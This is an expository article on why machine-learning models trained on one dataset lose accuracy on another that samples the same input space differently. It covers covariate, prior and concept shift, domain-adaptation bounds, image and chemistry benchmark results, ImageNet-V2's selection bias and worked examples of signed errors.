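# Why models fail to transfer between datasets that sample the same space differently

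## What does it mean for two datasets to sample the same space differently?

Machine-learning models often predict less accurately on a new dataset than on the one they were trained on, even when both contain the same kind of object. In *Dataset’s chemical diversity limits the generalizability of machine learning predictions*, Glavatskikh, Leguy and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network to predict the energies of small molecules from a dataset called QM9. Its average error was 1.0 kcal/mol (kilocalories per mole) on QM9 molecules held back from training, but 8.9 kcal/mol on molecules found only in PC9, a second dataset with the same chemical elements and size limit. Most of the large errors on the PC9 molecules were in the same direction.

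Chemists consider an energy accurate if its error is at most 1 kcal/mol. The same network met that standard on the first collection but did not on the second. The collections differ in which molecules they contain and in how their makers calculated the energies. Distinguishing these two differences requires some terminology.

### Sampling rules and labels

The input space is the set of all inputs a model could receive, for example every molecule with up to nine non-hydrogen atoms, or every possible photograph of a street. Here x is one input and y is its label, the quantity the model has to predict.

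No dataset covers such a space completely. Someone chooses which inputs to include, and some procedure labels each one. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) defines a "domain" as a probability distribution over inputs together with a function that labels them. Its terms "source" and "target" are still used. The source dataset trains the model, and the target dataset is another one on which someone tests or uses it. QM9 and PC9 both sample the space of small molecules, but they favour different parts of it because QM9's molecules come from a computer enumeration of possible structures, while PC9's come from PubChem, a public database of existing compounds.

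Labels can be noisy, so it is safer to replace the labelling function with a conditional distribution, p(y | x), the probability of each label for a given input. A dataset is a sample from the joint distribution p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x), where p(x) is the sampling rule and p(y | x) is the labelling procedure.

Most published accuracy figures come from a random train/test split of a single dataset. The researcher shuffles the items, trains on most of them and tests on the rest. Glavatskikh and colleagues trained on 110,000 molecules, used another 1,000 to decide when to stop training, and tested on the remainder. Shuffling gives the training and test sets the same p(x, y), apart from chance differences. The error on the test set, called the own-split error, therefore measures how well the model predicts new items chosen by the same rule and with the same kind of label.

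Some inputs cannot turn up in a given dataset at all, however large it grows. The support of a distribution is the region where inputs can turn up. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, use the standard definition:

supp(p) = { x : p(U) > 0 for every open set U that contains x }

A point x belongs to the support if every region around it, however small, has a nonzero probability of supplying an example. The overlap of two datasets is the intersection of their supports, the part of the input space that both sample. Support is all-or-nothing, so a chemical group that appears in one molecule in a million in a collection is in the support, even though a model will learn very little about it. With real data we see only samples from p(x), so the edges of the support are always partly a guess.

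Selection bias is a difference between a dataset and the population it stands for that arises from how someone chose the items. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, describe it with a selection variable s, equal to 1 if an item gets into the dataset and 0 if it does not. With the normalising constant written out, the dataset follows

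p(x, y | s = 1) = p(s = 1 | x, y) p(x, y) / p(s = 1)

and the damage depends on what determines s. If s is a coin toss, the dataset is a smaller copy of the population and nothing shifts. If s depends only on x, the mix of inputs changes but each input keeps its label. A lender is in this position when it approves loans on the strength of the application form and learns who defaults only among the people it approved. If s depends only on y, as when a researcher collects fewer examples of one class to save money, the proportions of the labels change. When s depends on both at once, any kind of shift can follow.

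Selection can only remove items from a population, so the support of a biased sample lies inside the support of the population. Moreno-Torres and colleagues require this before calling a problem selection bias. Two datasets built by different people usually don't meet this condition, because each contains things the other lacks, so neither is a biased sample of the other. It is better to think of both as biased samples of a larger population that neither covers.

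### Covariate, prior and concept shift

The joint distribution of inputs and labels splits into factors in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x) = p(y) p(x | y)

Researchers classify shifts by which of these factors differ between source (S) and target (T).

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes, p_S(x) ≠ p_T(x), but the relation of label to input stays the same, p_S(y | x) = p_T(y | x). *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model that is trained on daytime images and then has to work at night.

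In prior shift, the proportions of the labels change but the distribution of inputs within each label stays the same: p_S(y) ≠ p_T(y), while p_S(x | y) = p_T(x | y). *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023) gives the example of a handwritten digit classifier that is trained on decimal numbers and then applied to binary ones. The zeros and ones look the same as in training, but the digits 2 to 9 no longer appear.

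In concept shift, the relation between inputs and labels changes, so p_S(y | x) ≠ p_T(y | x). Ben-David and colleagues use the example of a spam filter transferred from one user to another, assuming that users mostly agree about what spam is. That assumption fails when one user treats as spam a newsletter that another reads every week, and the result is concept shift. A simple form of concept shift is a label offset, a systematic difference between two datasets' labels for the same item.

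*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of large general-purpose models, still uses this three-way division almost unchanged, but the names vary. González and colleagues list "label shift", "target shift", "class-prior change" and "global drift" among the synonyms for prior shift alone. Researchers also disagree about what counts as concept shift. Moreno-Torres and colleagues reserve the term for problems in which p(x) stays the same (or p(y), in problems where the label causes the input). They set aside cases where both factors change as rarer and, in their view in 2012, impossible to solve. The 2026 survey drops this restriction. Its broader definition is more practical for comparing whole collections, because two groups that label their items differently have rarely picked matching items.

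The categories overlap more than their formulas suggest, because prior shift also changes p(y | x), as González and colleagues point out. In an example from Moreno-Torres and colleagues, the inputs of two classes follow bell curves of equal width, centred at 2 for class 1 and at −2 for class 0. The classes are equally common in training, but class 1 makes up 70% of the test data. The two curves have the same height at x = 0, so an item there belongs to class 1 with probability 0.5 in training and 0.7 in the test. A change in p(y | x) alone is therefore weak evidence that anybody has redefined the labels.

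The usual measure of concept shift is the average difference between source and target labels over one dataset's inputs. Chen and Xia prove that this average has no definite value once that dataset contains inputs outside the overlap, which the other dataset cannot contain. If an input has no chance of appearing in the source, p_S(y | x) could take any value there without changing the source distribution, so more source data would not help. Chen and Xia propose pairing source inputs with nearby target inputs and comparing labels across the pairs. This measure is always well defined, but it will usually be above zero even when two datasets use the same labelling rule and merely sample different places, because their paired inputs will usually have different labels.

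### Errors with and without their signs

For item i, the signed error is the prediction minus the label, e_i = ŷ_i − y_i, so a negative value means that the model predicted too low. Over n items there are two natural averages:

MAE = (1/n) Σ |e_i|

mean signed error = (1/n) Σ e_i

MAE, the mean absolute error, measures how large the errors are. The mean signed error measures how far they lean to one side. Suppose two models make the following errors on the same four items:

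| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | MAE | Mean signed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | +3 | −1 | −3 | +1 | 2 | 0 |
| Second model | −3 | −1 | −3 | −1 | 2 | −2 |

The two models have the same MAE but need different treatment. Adding 2 to every prediction of the second model leaves errors of −1, +1, −1 and +1 and halves its MAE. Adding a constant to the first model's predictions would not lower its MAE. The difference also affects totals. If the pattern continued over a thousand items, the first model's total would be about right and the second's would be 2,000 too low.

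The absolute value of the mean signed error is at most the MAE, and the two are equal only when all nonzero errors have the same sign. Comparing them is a quick way to check whether a model's errors fall mostly in one direction or are spread across both. For a classifier with labels 0 and 1, the mean signed error is the share of items it assigns to class 1 minus the true share, so a classifier with more false positives than false negatives overestimates how common class 1 is.

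### Where the labels come from in chemistry and materials science

Much of the measured evidence on transfer between datasets concerns atoms and molecules, where the label is usually the output of another calculation. The energy of a molecule depends on its electrons, and solving the quantum mechanics exactly takes too much computation for all but the smallest systems. Density functional theory (DFT) is the usual compromise. It works with the density of electrons at each point in space instead of following all the electrons jointly, and it needs a formula, called a functional, for a part of the energy whose exact form is unknown. Chemists choose an approximate functional, such as the popular B3LYP, and a basis set, which is the set of simple mathematical functions the program uses to describe the electrons. For molecules, these two choices make up the level of theory. QM9 has energies at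 the level B3LYP/6-31G(2df,p) and PC9 at B3LYP/6-31G(d), which is the same functional with a different basis set, so a molecule in both datasets has a slightly different energy in each.

An interatomic potential is a function that calculates the potential energy of a set of atoms from their positions. *Six Open Questions in Machine-Learned Interatomic Potential Foundation Models* (Creed, Rein and colleagues, 2026) explains that the force on an atom is the negative derivative of that energy with respect to the atom's position, and that a simulation program can use these forces to move the atoms step by step. Machine-learned potentials imitate density functional theory (DFT) with a small fraction of the computation. Researchers have typically trained them on data from one source with one consistent set of settings.

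Datasets that are each internally consistent can still be hard to combine or compare. Behler, Ceriotti and colleagues (2026), in *A strategic roadmap for an atomistic machine-learning ecosystem*, warn that small differences in functional, basis set or convergence settings often make datasets numerically incompatible, even when each choice is defensible within its own project. A model trained on one of these datasets reproduces that dataset's level of theory. Testing it on a split of the same dataset will not expose the problem, because a consistent dataset "will validate well against itself even if it is systematically wrong". In the terms above, a change in the level of theory is a concept shift, because the same atomic configuration gets a different label.

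### A straight line on a curve

All of this fits into an example small enough to work through by hand. Let the true relation be y = x². In dataset A, x is uniform between 0 and 1. In dataset B, x is uniform between 0.5 and 2. The model is a straight line,

ŷ = a + bx

and least squares, which minimises the average squared error, picks a and b from whichever dataset serves as the source. Assume so many examples that chance plays no part. The line cannot bend, so it can match the curve only roughly on any stretch of x. It stands in for any model that is good enough where it has data without having captured the true rule.

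The supports are the intervals [0, 1] and [0.5, 2], and the overlap runs from 0.5 to 1. This stretch holds half of A but only a third of B, because B spreads its examples over a longer interval:

(1 − 0.5) / (2 − 0.5) = 1/3

An overlap figure therefore means little unless the reader knows which dataset's items were counted. A and B can also overlap substantially without sharing any items, because two independent draws from a continuous range almost never produce the same x.

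Every x has the same label in both datasets, so the difference between A and B is covariate shift. It also satisfies the formula for prior shift. Each y comes from only one positive x, so p(x | y) is the same in both datasets, but the labels range from 0 to 1 in A and from 0.25 to 4 in B. Moreno-Torres and colleagues classify such cases by which variable determines the other. Here x determines y, just as the positions of the atoms determine a DFT energy, so by their rule this is covariate shift.

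A second version of the example keeps the same inputs but adds an offset of 0.2 to every label in B, so that y = x² + 0.2 there. At x = 0.8, the label is 0.64 in A and 0.84 in B, so comparing the datasets near that point shows the discrepancy. At x = 1.5, only B has a label, 2.45, and nobody can tell from A whether the labelling added 0.2 or the curve is that high.

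## Why can a model pass its own dataset's test and fail on another dataset?

A random split works much like an opinion poll: the own-split error comes from a random sample and estimates the model's average error on everything the source dataset could have contained. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far off that estimate can be. If each item's error lies between 0 and 1, and nobody used the n test items to build or choose the model, then

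P( |test error − true error| ≥ t ) ≤ 2 exp(−2nt²)

With n = 10,000 and t = 0.02, the right-hand side is about 0.0007. A classifier that gets 10% of 10,000 test images wrong therefore almost certainly has a true error rate between 8% and 12%. This holds for any kind of model or data.

The "true error" that a dataset's own test set estimates is an average over the source distribution. *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018) points out that Hoeffding's inequality fails when the test items come from one distribution and the items of interest from another, and that the usual guarantee on the error then fails too. A larger test set does not help, because it only gives a more precise estimate of the error on the source distribution.

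Some simple bookkeeping shows how a low own-split error can go with a large error elsewhere. Divide the input space into regions. The error on a dataset is then

error = Σ (share of the dataset's items in region r) × (model's error rate in region r)

Suppose a classifier misclassifies 40% of the items in one region and 2% everywhere else, and that this region supplies 1% of the source dataset but half of the target dataset. The classifier's error is 2.4% on the source and 21% on the target. Every label is correct and the whole target lies in the overlap, so the difference comes entirely from the region's share of each dataset. If the source contained no items from the region, the classifier could be wrong on every item there without raising its error on the source's test split.

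### A bound on the target error

Ben-David and colleagues proved a limit on how large the target error can get. It applies to a classifier h that gives yes/no answers and belongs to some family of classifiers, such as all linear ones:

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

Here ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) are the shares of source and target items that h gets wrong. A test on the source dataset's own test split estimates ε_S(h) but gives no information about the other two terms.

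The divergence d(S, T) measures how much the inputs of the two datasets differ, as far as this family of classifiers can register. Take any two classifiers from the family and record how often they disagree with each other on source inputs and on target inputs. Half the divergence is the largest gap between those two rates that any pair can produce:

½ d(S, T) = max over h, h′ of | P_S(h ≠ h′) − P_T(h ≠ h′) |

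Computing d requires no labels. If the target photographs are all slightly brighter but no classifier in the family responds to brightness, the difference in brightness does not increase d.

The last term is the lowest combined error that one classifier from the family can reach on both datasets:

λ = min over h of [ ε_S(h) + ε_T(h) ]

Even the best single model in a family has a large combined error on two datasets when they give different labels to the same inputs, or when the family is too simple to fit both datasets at once. In either case, *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) notes that making the two datasets' inputs more alike may not be enough for a model to transfer.

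To prove the bound, let h* be the classifier that achieves λ. On a target item, h can be wrong only if h* is wrong or the two disagree, so ε_T(h) is at most ε_T(h*) plus their rate of disagreement on the target. By the definition of d, that rate is at most their rate of disagreement on the source plus ½ d. They can disagree on a source item only if one of them is wrong, so they do so at a rate of at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*). Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

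We can compute the bound for the earlier example, where dataset A is uniform between 0 and 1 and dataset B between 0.5 and 2. This time the label is "yes" if x is above some threshold and "no" otherwise, and the family consists of all thresholds. Two thresholds disagree only on the interval between them, so d depends on the interval whose share of A differs most from its share of B. The interval from 0 to 1 holds all of A and a third of B, and no other interval has a larger gap, so ½ d = 2/3. The true threshold makes no errors on either dataset, so λ = 0. A classifier with no errors on A therefore has an error of at most 2/3 on B.

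Suppose the true threshold is 0.75. A has plenty of examples on both sides of it, so a trained classifier learns it and has zero error on B, even though the bound allows an error of 2/3. Now suppose the true threshold is 1. Every item in A is a "no", so a classifier with its threshold at 2 makes no errors on A. On B it misclassifies everything between 1 and 2, which is two thirds of the items, the most the bound allows.

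The bound is exact in the worst case but far too pessimistic in the other, because it must hold for even the worst pair of classifiers in the family. Training usually does better than that.

The numbers are worse with real data. Ben-David and colleagues tested their theory on Amazon reviews by training classifiers on reviews of one type of product and using them to tell positive from negative reviews of clothing. When the training reviews were of books or DVDs, their estimate of the distance alone was well above 1/2, the error rate of a coin toss. The full theorem also has a term that accounts for seeing only a sample of the inputs. With 5,000 to 6,000 unlabelled reviews of each product type and 1,600 word features, that term is about 9, although no error can exceed 1. Also, λ can't be estimated without labelled target data, and anyone with enough of that could train on the target directly.

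Still, the product types farther from clothing did give higher errors on clothing, as the theory predicts. The bound is more useful for listing what can go wrong than for estimating the size of the error. *Domain Adaptation* (Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh, 2009) extended this kind of bound from yes/no answers to a wide family of error measures.

A better theorem would still need assumptions. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010) proved that a learner with labelled source data and unlabelled target data is not guaranteed to succeed under pure covariate shift, where each input keeps its label. There is still no guarantee if we add only the assumption that the two datasets have similar inputs, or only the assumption that some classifier does well on both.

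A model can fail on a second dataset even when the two datasets have similar inputs with the same labels, because "similar" here means only that no classifier in the family can separate the datasets. Two datasets can interleave finely enough to meet that condition without sharing a single input. The source labels then put no constraint on the target labels.

A common approach is to assume that the target's support lies inside the source's and that no kind of input is more than w times as common in the target as in the source, for some finite w. *PAC Learning Guarantees Under Covariate Shift* (2018) makes this assumption because training may provide no useful information about the target if the two don't overlap at all. No such w exists for A and B, because two thirds of B lies where A has no data. Swapping source and target doesn't help, because B has no data below 0.5, where A does. Most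 pairs of datasets from different makers have the same problem.

Extrapolation can still work outside the overlap. With the threshold at 0.75, the classifier got everything between 1 and 2 right. This relied on the assumption that there is only one threshold, which no amount of data from A could have tested.

### Image datasets tested against each other

Torralba and Efros demonstrated this on a large scale in computer vision in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (2011). They took six collections of photographs with cars and people labeled, trained the standard classifiers of the day on each collection, and tested each classifier on all six. To keep the comparison fair, they trained every car classifier on 500 images with a car and 2,000 without.

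The scores below are average precision for deciding whether an image contains a car. A score of 100 means the classifier ranks every image with a car above every image without one.

| Trained on | Score on its own test set | Mean score on the other five | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUN09 | 28.2 | 19.8 | 30% |
| LabelMe | 34.0 | 24.5 | 28% |
| PASCAL VOC 2007 | 35.2 | 32.6 | 7% |
| ImageNet | 57.4 | 34.4 | 40% |
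| Caltech-101 | 96.9 | 26.7 | 73% |
| MSRC | 68.4 | 26.8 | 61% |
| Mean | 53.4 | 27.5 | 48% |

Of all the classifiers in the study, the one trained on Caltech-101 scored highest on its own dataset's test set, but it had one of the largest gaps between that score and its performance on other datasets. On the other five datasets, it did worse than the PASCAL classifier, whose score on its own test set was barely a third as high.

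The rows mix how well a classifier transfers with how hard the other collections are. For classifying people, the classifier trained on ImageNet scored 20.7 on its own test set and 33.9 on the others, mainly because Caltech-101 and MSRC are easy. The bottom row avoids this problem because every collection is a target equally often in both averages. For the other tasks, the corresponding means fell between a model's own test set and the others, from 43.7 to 23.4 for classifying people, from 72.4 to 44.8 for locating cars and from 71.1 to 45.6 for locating people.

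Torralba and Efros found the result surprising because most of the collections came from the same place, the internet. They suggested several causes. Selection bias, in their sense, means that collectors prefer certain kinds of image, such as street scenes or the results of keyword searches. Capture bias arises because photographers tend to photograph an object in similar ways. Caltech-101's cars, for example, mostly appear from the side. Both biases change p(x), so they are forms of covariate shift. Label bias, where annotators disagree about what a category covers, is a concept shift.

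Their remaining cause is negative-set bias. A car classifier learns from images with and without cars, but no collection can represent everything that isn't a car. The classifier may therefore learn only enough to separate cars from the other things in its own collection.

Torralba and Efros tested the bias in negative examples directly. They kept each collection's own cars but drew the negative examples from all six collections, without changing their number. Performance fell by about 20% for SUN09, LabelMe and PASCAL. No comparable experiment measured how much the other biases contribute, but a classifier could often tell which collection a photograph came from, which shows that the selections differ.

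These classifiers relied on hand-designed image features and are long obsolete, but the drops have outlived them. Chakraborty, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Cross-Dataset Object Detection Generalization under Domain Specificity*, trained the same neural network separately on several modern collections. On a scale from 0 to 1, it scored 0.376 on its own test set when trained on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, and 0.402 when trained on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes for driving. Transfer between the two gave 0.206 in one direction and 0.015 in the other. (The paper's table and its text disagree about which direction is which.)

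Chakraborty and colleagues scored only the object categories that both datasets share. To see how much of the remaining loss came from differences in naming, they also replaced each predicted label with the target dataset's label closest in meaning. This raised the cross-dataset scores by 0.012 to 0.036, so most of the loss had some other cause.

The same thing happens in narrower fields. In *A Dataset-Centric Benchmark of Deep Learning Methods for Grape Leaf Disease Classification*, Canoski, Spasev and colleagues (2026) found that models scored almost perfectly on the test splits of several leaf photograph collections they were trained on. Accuracy fell sharply when the models were tested on a different collection, especially when they had to locate the disease as well as name it. The researchers also checked for identical images across collections, because some public datasets are repackaged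 versions of older ones. Testing on such a copy appears to use a new dataset but partly reuses the training data.

### What happens with a deliberate copy

These collections had different makers with different aims, so we would expect them to differ, but accuracy can also drop on a deliberate copy of a test set. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set for ImageNet, for years the main benchmark in image classification. They repeated the original procedure as closely as they could, taking photographs from the same website, Flickr, from around the same years, and paying crowd workers to check them with the original instructions. Accuracy on the 10,000 new images, now called ImageNet-V2, was 11 to 14 percentage points lower than on the original test images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on a similar copy of CIFAR-10, a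 benchmark of small images.

Chance cannot explain drops of this size. With 10,000 images, the 95% confidence interval for accuracy is at most one point either way.

Overuse of the old test set was another possible cause, but the results suggest it was not the main one. Researchers had compared models on the same images for almost a decade, which violates the condition that test items play no part in choosing the model. If this had caused most of the drop, later models should have lost the most accuracy, because they came after more rounds of tuning, but they lost slightly less. AlexNet, an early neural network, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%, and the best model in the study fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. The models' ranking hardly changed, and each extra point on the old test set went with about 1.1 extra points on the new one.

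The remaining explanation was a difference between the two distributions. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder, and they could recover the original accuracies almost exactly by testing on only the easiest images they had collected. But they had tried to match the original difficulty, so it was unclear why the new images would be harder.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the drop in accuracy to how the datasets were matched. Recht and colleagues had matched them on selection frequency, the share of annotators who agree that an image shows its labelled class. If 40% of ImageNet's goldfish pictures had a frequency between 0.6 and 0.8, four of the ten new goldfish pictures came from that range. But each image had only about ten annotators, so its measured frequency was a noisy estimate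 of the true one.

Engstrom and colleagues use coins to explain the problem. One pile holds rigged coins that always land heads, and another holds fair coins. We flip every coin ten times and keep the fair coins that land heads every time. Their records match those of the rigged coins, but about half of their next ten flips will be tails. In the same way, an unfiltered Flickr photograph with a high measured frequency is often a mediocre one that scored well by chance. ImageNet's images came from a better pool, so chance accounts for less of their scores.

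They also give a simple mathematical model. Let s be an image's true selection frequency. Among unfiltered Flickr images s follows a Beta(α, β) distribution, a flexible family of curves on the range from 0 to 1, and among ImageNet images it follows Beta(α + 1, β), which leans towards higher values. If n annotators rate each image, matching on the measured frequency produces a new dataset in which s follows

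n/(n + α + β) · p_ImageNet(s) + (α + β)/(n + α + β) · p_Flickr(s)

With n = 10 and α = β = 2, the weights are 10/14 and 4/14, so the copy behaves as if 71% of its images came from ImageNet's distribution and 29% had not been filtered.

Where those weights come from is not hard to see. For these values, p_ImageNet(s) / p_Flickr(s) = 2s, so a collector who knew s would keep Flickr images in proportion to 2s. The collector knows only k, the number of annotators out of ten who selected the image, and matching on k turns out to mean keeping images in proportion to (k + 2)/7. An image with true frequency s gets k = 10s selections on average, so its chance of selection is proportional to

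(10s + 2)/7 = (10/14) · 2s + 4/14

The part with 2s is the correct filter. The constant 4/14 does no filtering because it is the same for every image, good or bad.

In this model, the true frequency averages 0.60 in ImageNet and 0.57 in the copy, although the measured frequencies match. With 40 annotators, the unfiltered share would fall to 4/44, or 9%, but no finite number of annotators would bring it to zero. The values of α and β are illustrative, so the 29% is not an estimate for the real ImageNet-V2.

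For the real dataset, Engstrom and colleagues collected new ratings from 40 annotators per image. Recht and colleagues had found a slightly higher average selection frequency for the new images (73%) than for the original ones (71%). In the new ratings, the original images averaged 85.2% and the new images 80.7%. Both figures probably rose because Engstrom and colleagues changed some details, such as how they screened workers. The gap between the two averages is more reliable than the averages themselves, because the workers could not tell which dataset an image came from.

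Correcting for this bias reduces the estimated fall in accuracy from 11.7 points (± 1.0) to 3.6 points (± 1.5). Models do perform worse on ImageNet-V2, so the original measurement was right. But about 8 of the 11.7 points come from a selection effect that is hard to detect when researchers use the same ratings both to match the datasets and to check the match. If a careful attempt to repeat one procedure can go wrong by that much, we should expect larger differences between datasets that nobody tried to match.

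### Accuracy on the line

Model rankings often stay stable between datasets, as they did on ImageNet-V2. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and plotted each one's accuracy on a target test set against its accuracy on a source test set. For many pairs of datasets, the points fell almost exactly on a straight line once they rescaled both axes with the probit function, which stretches accuracies close to 0% and 100%. The line explained 99.6% of the variation (R² = 0.996) for 219 ImageNet models tested on ImageNet-V2, and 98.4% for models tested on satellite images from later years.

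The lines depended little on the kind of model. On CIFAR-10 and its copies, old methods such as nearest neighbours fell on the same line as modern neural networks. Training a model longer or on more data moved it along that line.

The line relating target accuracy to source accuracy usually lies below the diagonal, so target accuracy is lower than source accuracy but predictable from it. The bound of Ben-David and colleagues does not account for this pattern. It limits the gap between source and target error, so it gives a close estimate of target error only when the two are nearly equal.

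Miller and colleagues offer a simplified explanation. Suppose the two classes form bell-shaped clouds in a space with many dimensions. In the target dataset, the centres of the clouds are closer together by some factor and have also moved in a random direction. A classifier trained without knowledge of that direction is almost unaffected by it, because in a high-dimensional space two unrelated directions are nearly perpendicular. What remains is the change in separation, which affects every linear classifier in the same way:

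probit(target accuracy) ≈ slope × probit(source accuracy)

If the separation shrinks to 0.7 of its old value while the spread of the clouds stays the same, the slope is 0.7. A model with 90% accuracy on the source then has about 81.5% on the target, and one with 95% has about 87.5%.

The pattern has clear exceptions. One is Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from several hospitals, in which the model has to detect tumours. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% accuracy on the source hospitals had accuracies from about 50% (chance level) to 95% on a new hospital. The linear fit was also poor for CIFAR-10 images with ordinary random noise (R² = 0.44), but much better when the noise had the same correlations between pixels as the images (R² = 0.93).

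Where the line exists, it can be used to estimate accuracy on the target dataset without labels. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) reports that the rate at which pairs of models agree with each other also follows a line, and measuring agreement requires no labels. But labelling a few target items is still the safest way to find out whether a new dataset resembles ImageNet-V2 or Camelyon17.

Source and target accuracy can also be negatively correlated, in which case the model that scores best on its own dataset's test is a poor choice for the target. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that wrong labels in the training data, combined with many input features irrelevant to the label, can be enough to cause this.

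*Data Curation Matters* (2025) examined tabular data converted into text embeddings, the lists of numbers that language models use to represent text. It linked training on uncurated embeddings to misleading predictions of how well a model would perform on the target dataset. It also compared models by an F1 score that gives rare classes the same weight as common ones, because plain accuracy can miss a shift in the balance of the classes.

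*Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) describes a way to test whether a language model's success on one target dataset predicts its success on another. The method first removes the part of each score that performance on the source dataset already predicts. Otherwise, scores on two target datasets could correlate just because better models tend to do better on both.

Recognising unfamiliar inputs is a separate ability from classifying them correctly, and it doesn't keep improving with source accuracy either. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compared 56 image classifiers and found that detection of inputs from outside the source distribution improved with source accuracy up to about 76%, the accuracy of a standard baseline network, and then declined very slightly.

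Even across successive versions of one model, performance on its own distribution can fail to predict performance elsewhere. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) followed a model through training and found steady improvement on its own distribution but no such trend outside it. The version with the best accuracy on the outside data was among the worst there by perplexity, a measure that heavily penalises confident mistakes. Training had made the model more confident, which was justified on its own distribution but often not on other data.

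## Why do the errors lean to one side?

A model's errors on a new dataset often lean to one side, which random noise does not explain. Glavatskikh and colleagues found this with the PC9 molecules.

### Noise averages out

Suppose each label is a true value plus noise, y = f(x) + ε, and the noise averages zero at every x. Over n target items, the noise typically shifts the mean signed error by about σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. With σ = 1 and 10,000 items, the shift is about 0.01.

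Noise in the training labels mostly cancels too. Ting (2025) points out in *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values II* that a model that minimises squared error estimates the average label at each x, so label errors add scatter to its predictions but no systematic bias. With a finite training set, noise can still tilt a fitted line by chance, which makes its predictions far to one side of the data all too high or all too low. In the running example, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 on 1,000 items from A would typically move the line's average prediction between x = 1 and x = 2 by about 0.01, with either direction equally likely.

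Training also removes any lean on the source dataset itself. The mean squared error equals the variance of the errors plus the square of the mean signed error. If a model's errors averaged +0.3, subtracting 0.3 from every prediction would lower its mean squared error by 0.09, and almost any training method will find that improvement. *Predicting the global far-infrared SED of galaxies via machine learning techniques* (2019) describes a neural network whose mean error was about 0.01 across all wavelength bands, negligible beside the scatter. (A model trained to minimise the MAE predicts medians instead of averages, so lopsided noise can leave it with some lean even on the source.)

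A model can be quite inaccurate on its own test split and still have a mean signed error near zero. Errors that clearly lean to one side on another dataset point to a difference between the two datasets.

### Splitting the mean signed error

Let f(x) be the average label that the source's labelling procedure gives to input x, and let δ(x) be how much higher the target's procedure labels the same input. The signed error on a target item is then

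ŷ − y = [ŷ(x) − f(x)] − δ(x) − noise

Now average over the target dataset. The noise drops out. If a share q of the target items lies in the overlap, the rest splits into three parts:

mean signed error = q · M_in + (1 − q) · M_out − δ̄

Here M_in is the average of ŷ(x) − f(x) over the target items in the overlap, M_out is the same average over the target items outside it, and δ̄ is the average label offset over all target items. The equation holds for any model. M_in is usually small if the model is flexible and the source has plenty of data throughout the overlap. The source data do not limit M_out.

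In the running example, the source is dataset A, with x uniform between 0 and 1 and y = x². The slope of the least-squares line is the covariance of x and y divided by the variance of x. Both equal 1/12, so the slope is 1. The line passes through the average point (1/2, 1/3), which gives

ŷ = x − 1/6

On A, this line has a root-mean-square error of 0.075 and a mean signed error of zero. The table shows its mean signed errors on dataset B, where x is uniform between 0.5 and 2. The last column is for the version of the example in which all of B's labels are 0.2 higher.

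| Part of B | Share of B | Same labelling | B's labels 0.2 higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap (0.5 to 1) | 1/3 | 0 | −0.2 |
| Outside it (1 to 2) | 2/3 | −1.0 | −1.2 |
| All of B | 1 | −0.667 | −0.867 |

With the same labelling, the MAE on B is 0.69, and the predictions are too low by 0.667 on average. These values are nearly equal, so almost all of the error is in one direction.

The mean signed error in the overlap is zero partly by luck. The line is too high from 0.5 to about 0.79 and too low from there to 1, and these errors cancel. If B started at 0.75, the mean signed error in the remaining overlap would be −0.06, even though every label would be the same. When a model is too simple, its errors can lean to one side even where both datasets have data, because the target dataset may have more of its points where the model errs in that direction.

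### A label offset

If the target's labels are higher than the source's for the same items, the model predicts too low by the difference. More source data or a more flexible model will not help, because the model reproduces the source's labels correctly. Different versions of DFT produce such offsets.

Swapping the source and target reverses the sign of the error, because a model trained on B's raised labels predicts values that are 0.2 too high on A. An offset can also vary with the input. If the target's labels are higher for some kinds of molecule and lower for others, the average offset may be near zero even though the errors on each kind are large.

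### A truth that bends away from the fit

Beyond x = 1, the line continues at the same slope while x² gets steeper, so every prediction there is too low. If the true function flattened out instead, as √x does, a line fitted on A would give predictions that are too high for most larger values of x.

Swapping the datasets does not change this sign. The best line on B is ŷ = 2.5x − 1.375, and its mean signed error on A is −0.46 overall, −0.08 in the overlap and −0.83 below 0.5. The error is negative because a line fitted to one stretch of an upward-bending curve runs below the curve on both sides of that stretch. Raising B's labels by 0.2 makes the mean signed error 0.2 more negative from A to B, at −0.87, and 0.2 less negative from B to A, at −0.26.

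Many neural networks behave like straight lines outside their training data, so a line can stand in for them there. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, studied basic networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. Along any straight path away from the origin, the predictions became almost exactly linear soon after leaving the training data, and a fitted straight line explained more than 99% of their variation. The networks failed to extrapolate quadratic, cosine and square-root functions, but they did well on linear ones if the training data covered enough directions.

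Xu and colleagues proved this for very wide networks with two layers, and they found the same pattern in experiments at other depths and widths. The theorem applies only to ReLU networks. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) warns against using individual units to predict how other networks extrapolate. When measured, a GELU network's output diverged on both sides, although a single GELU unit, a smooth relative of ReLU, flattens out on one side.

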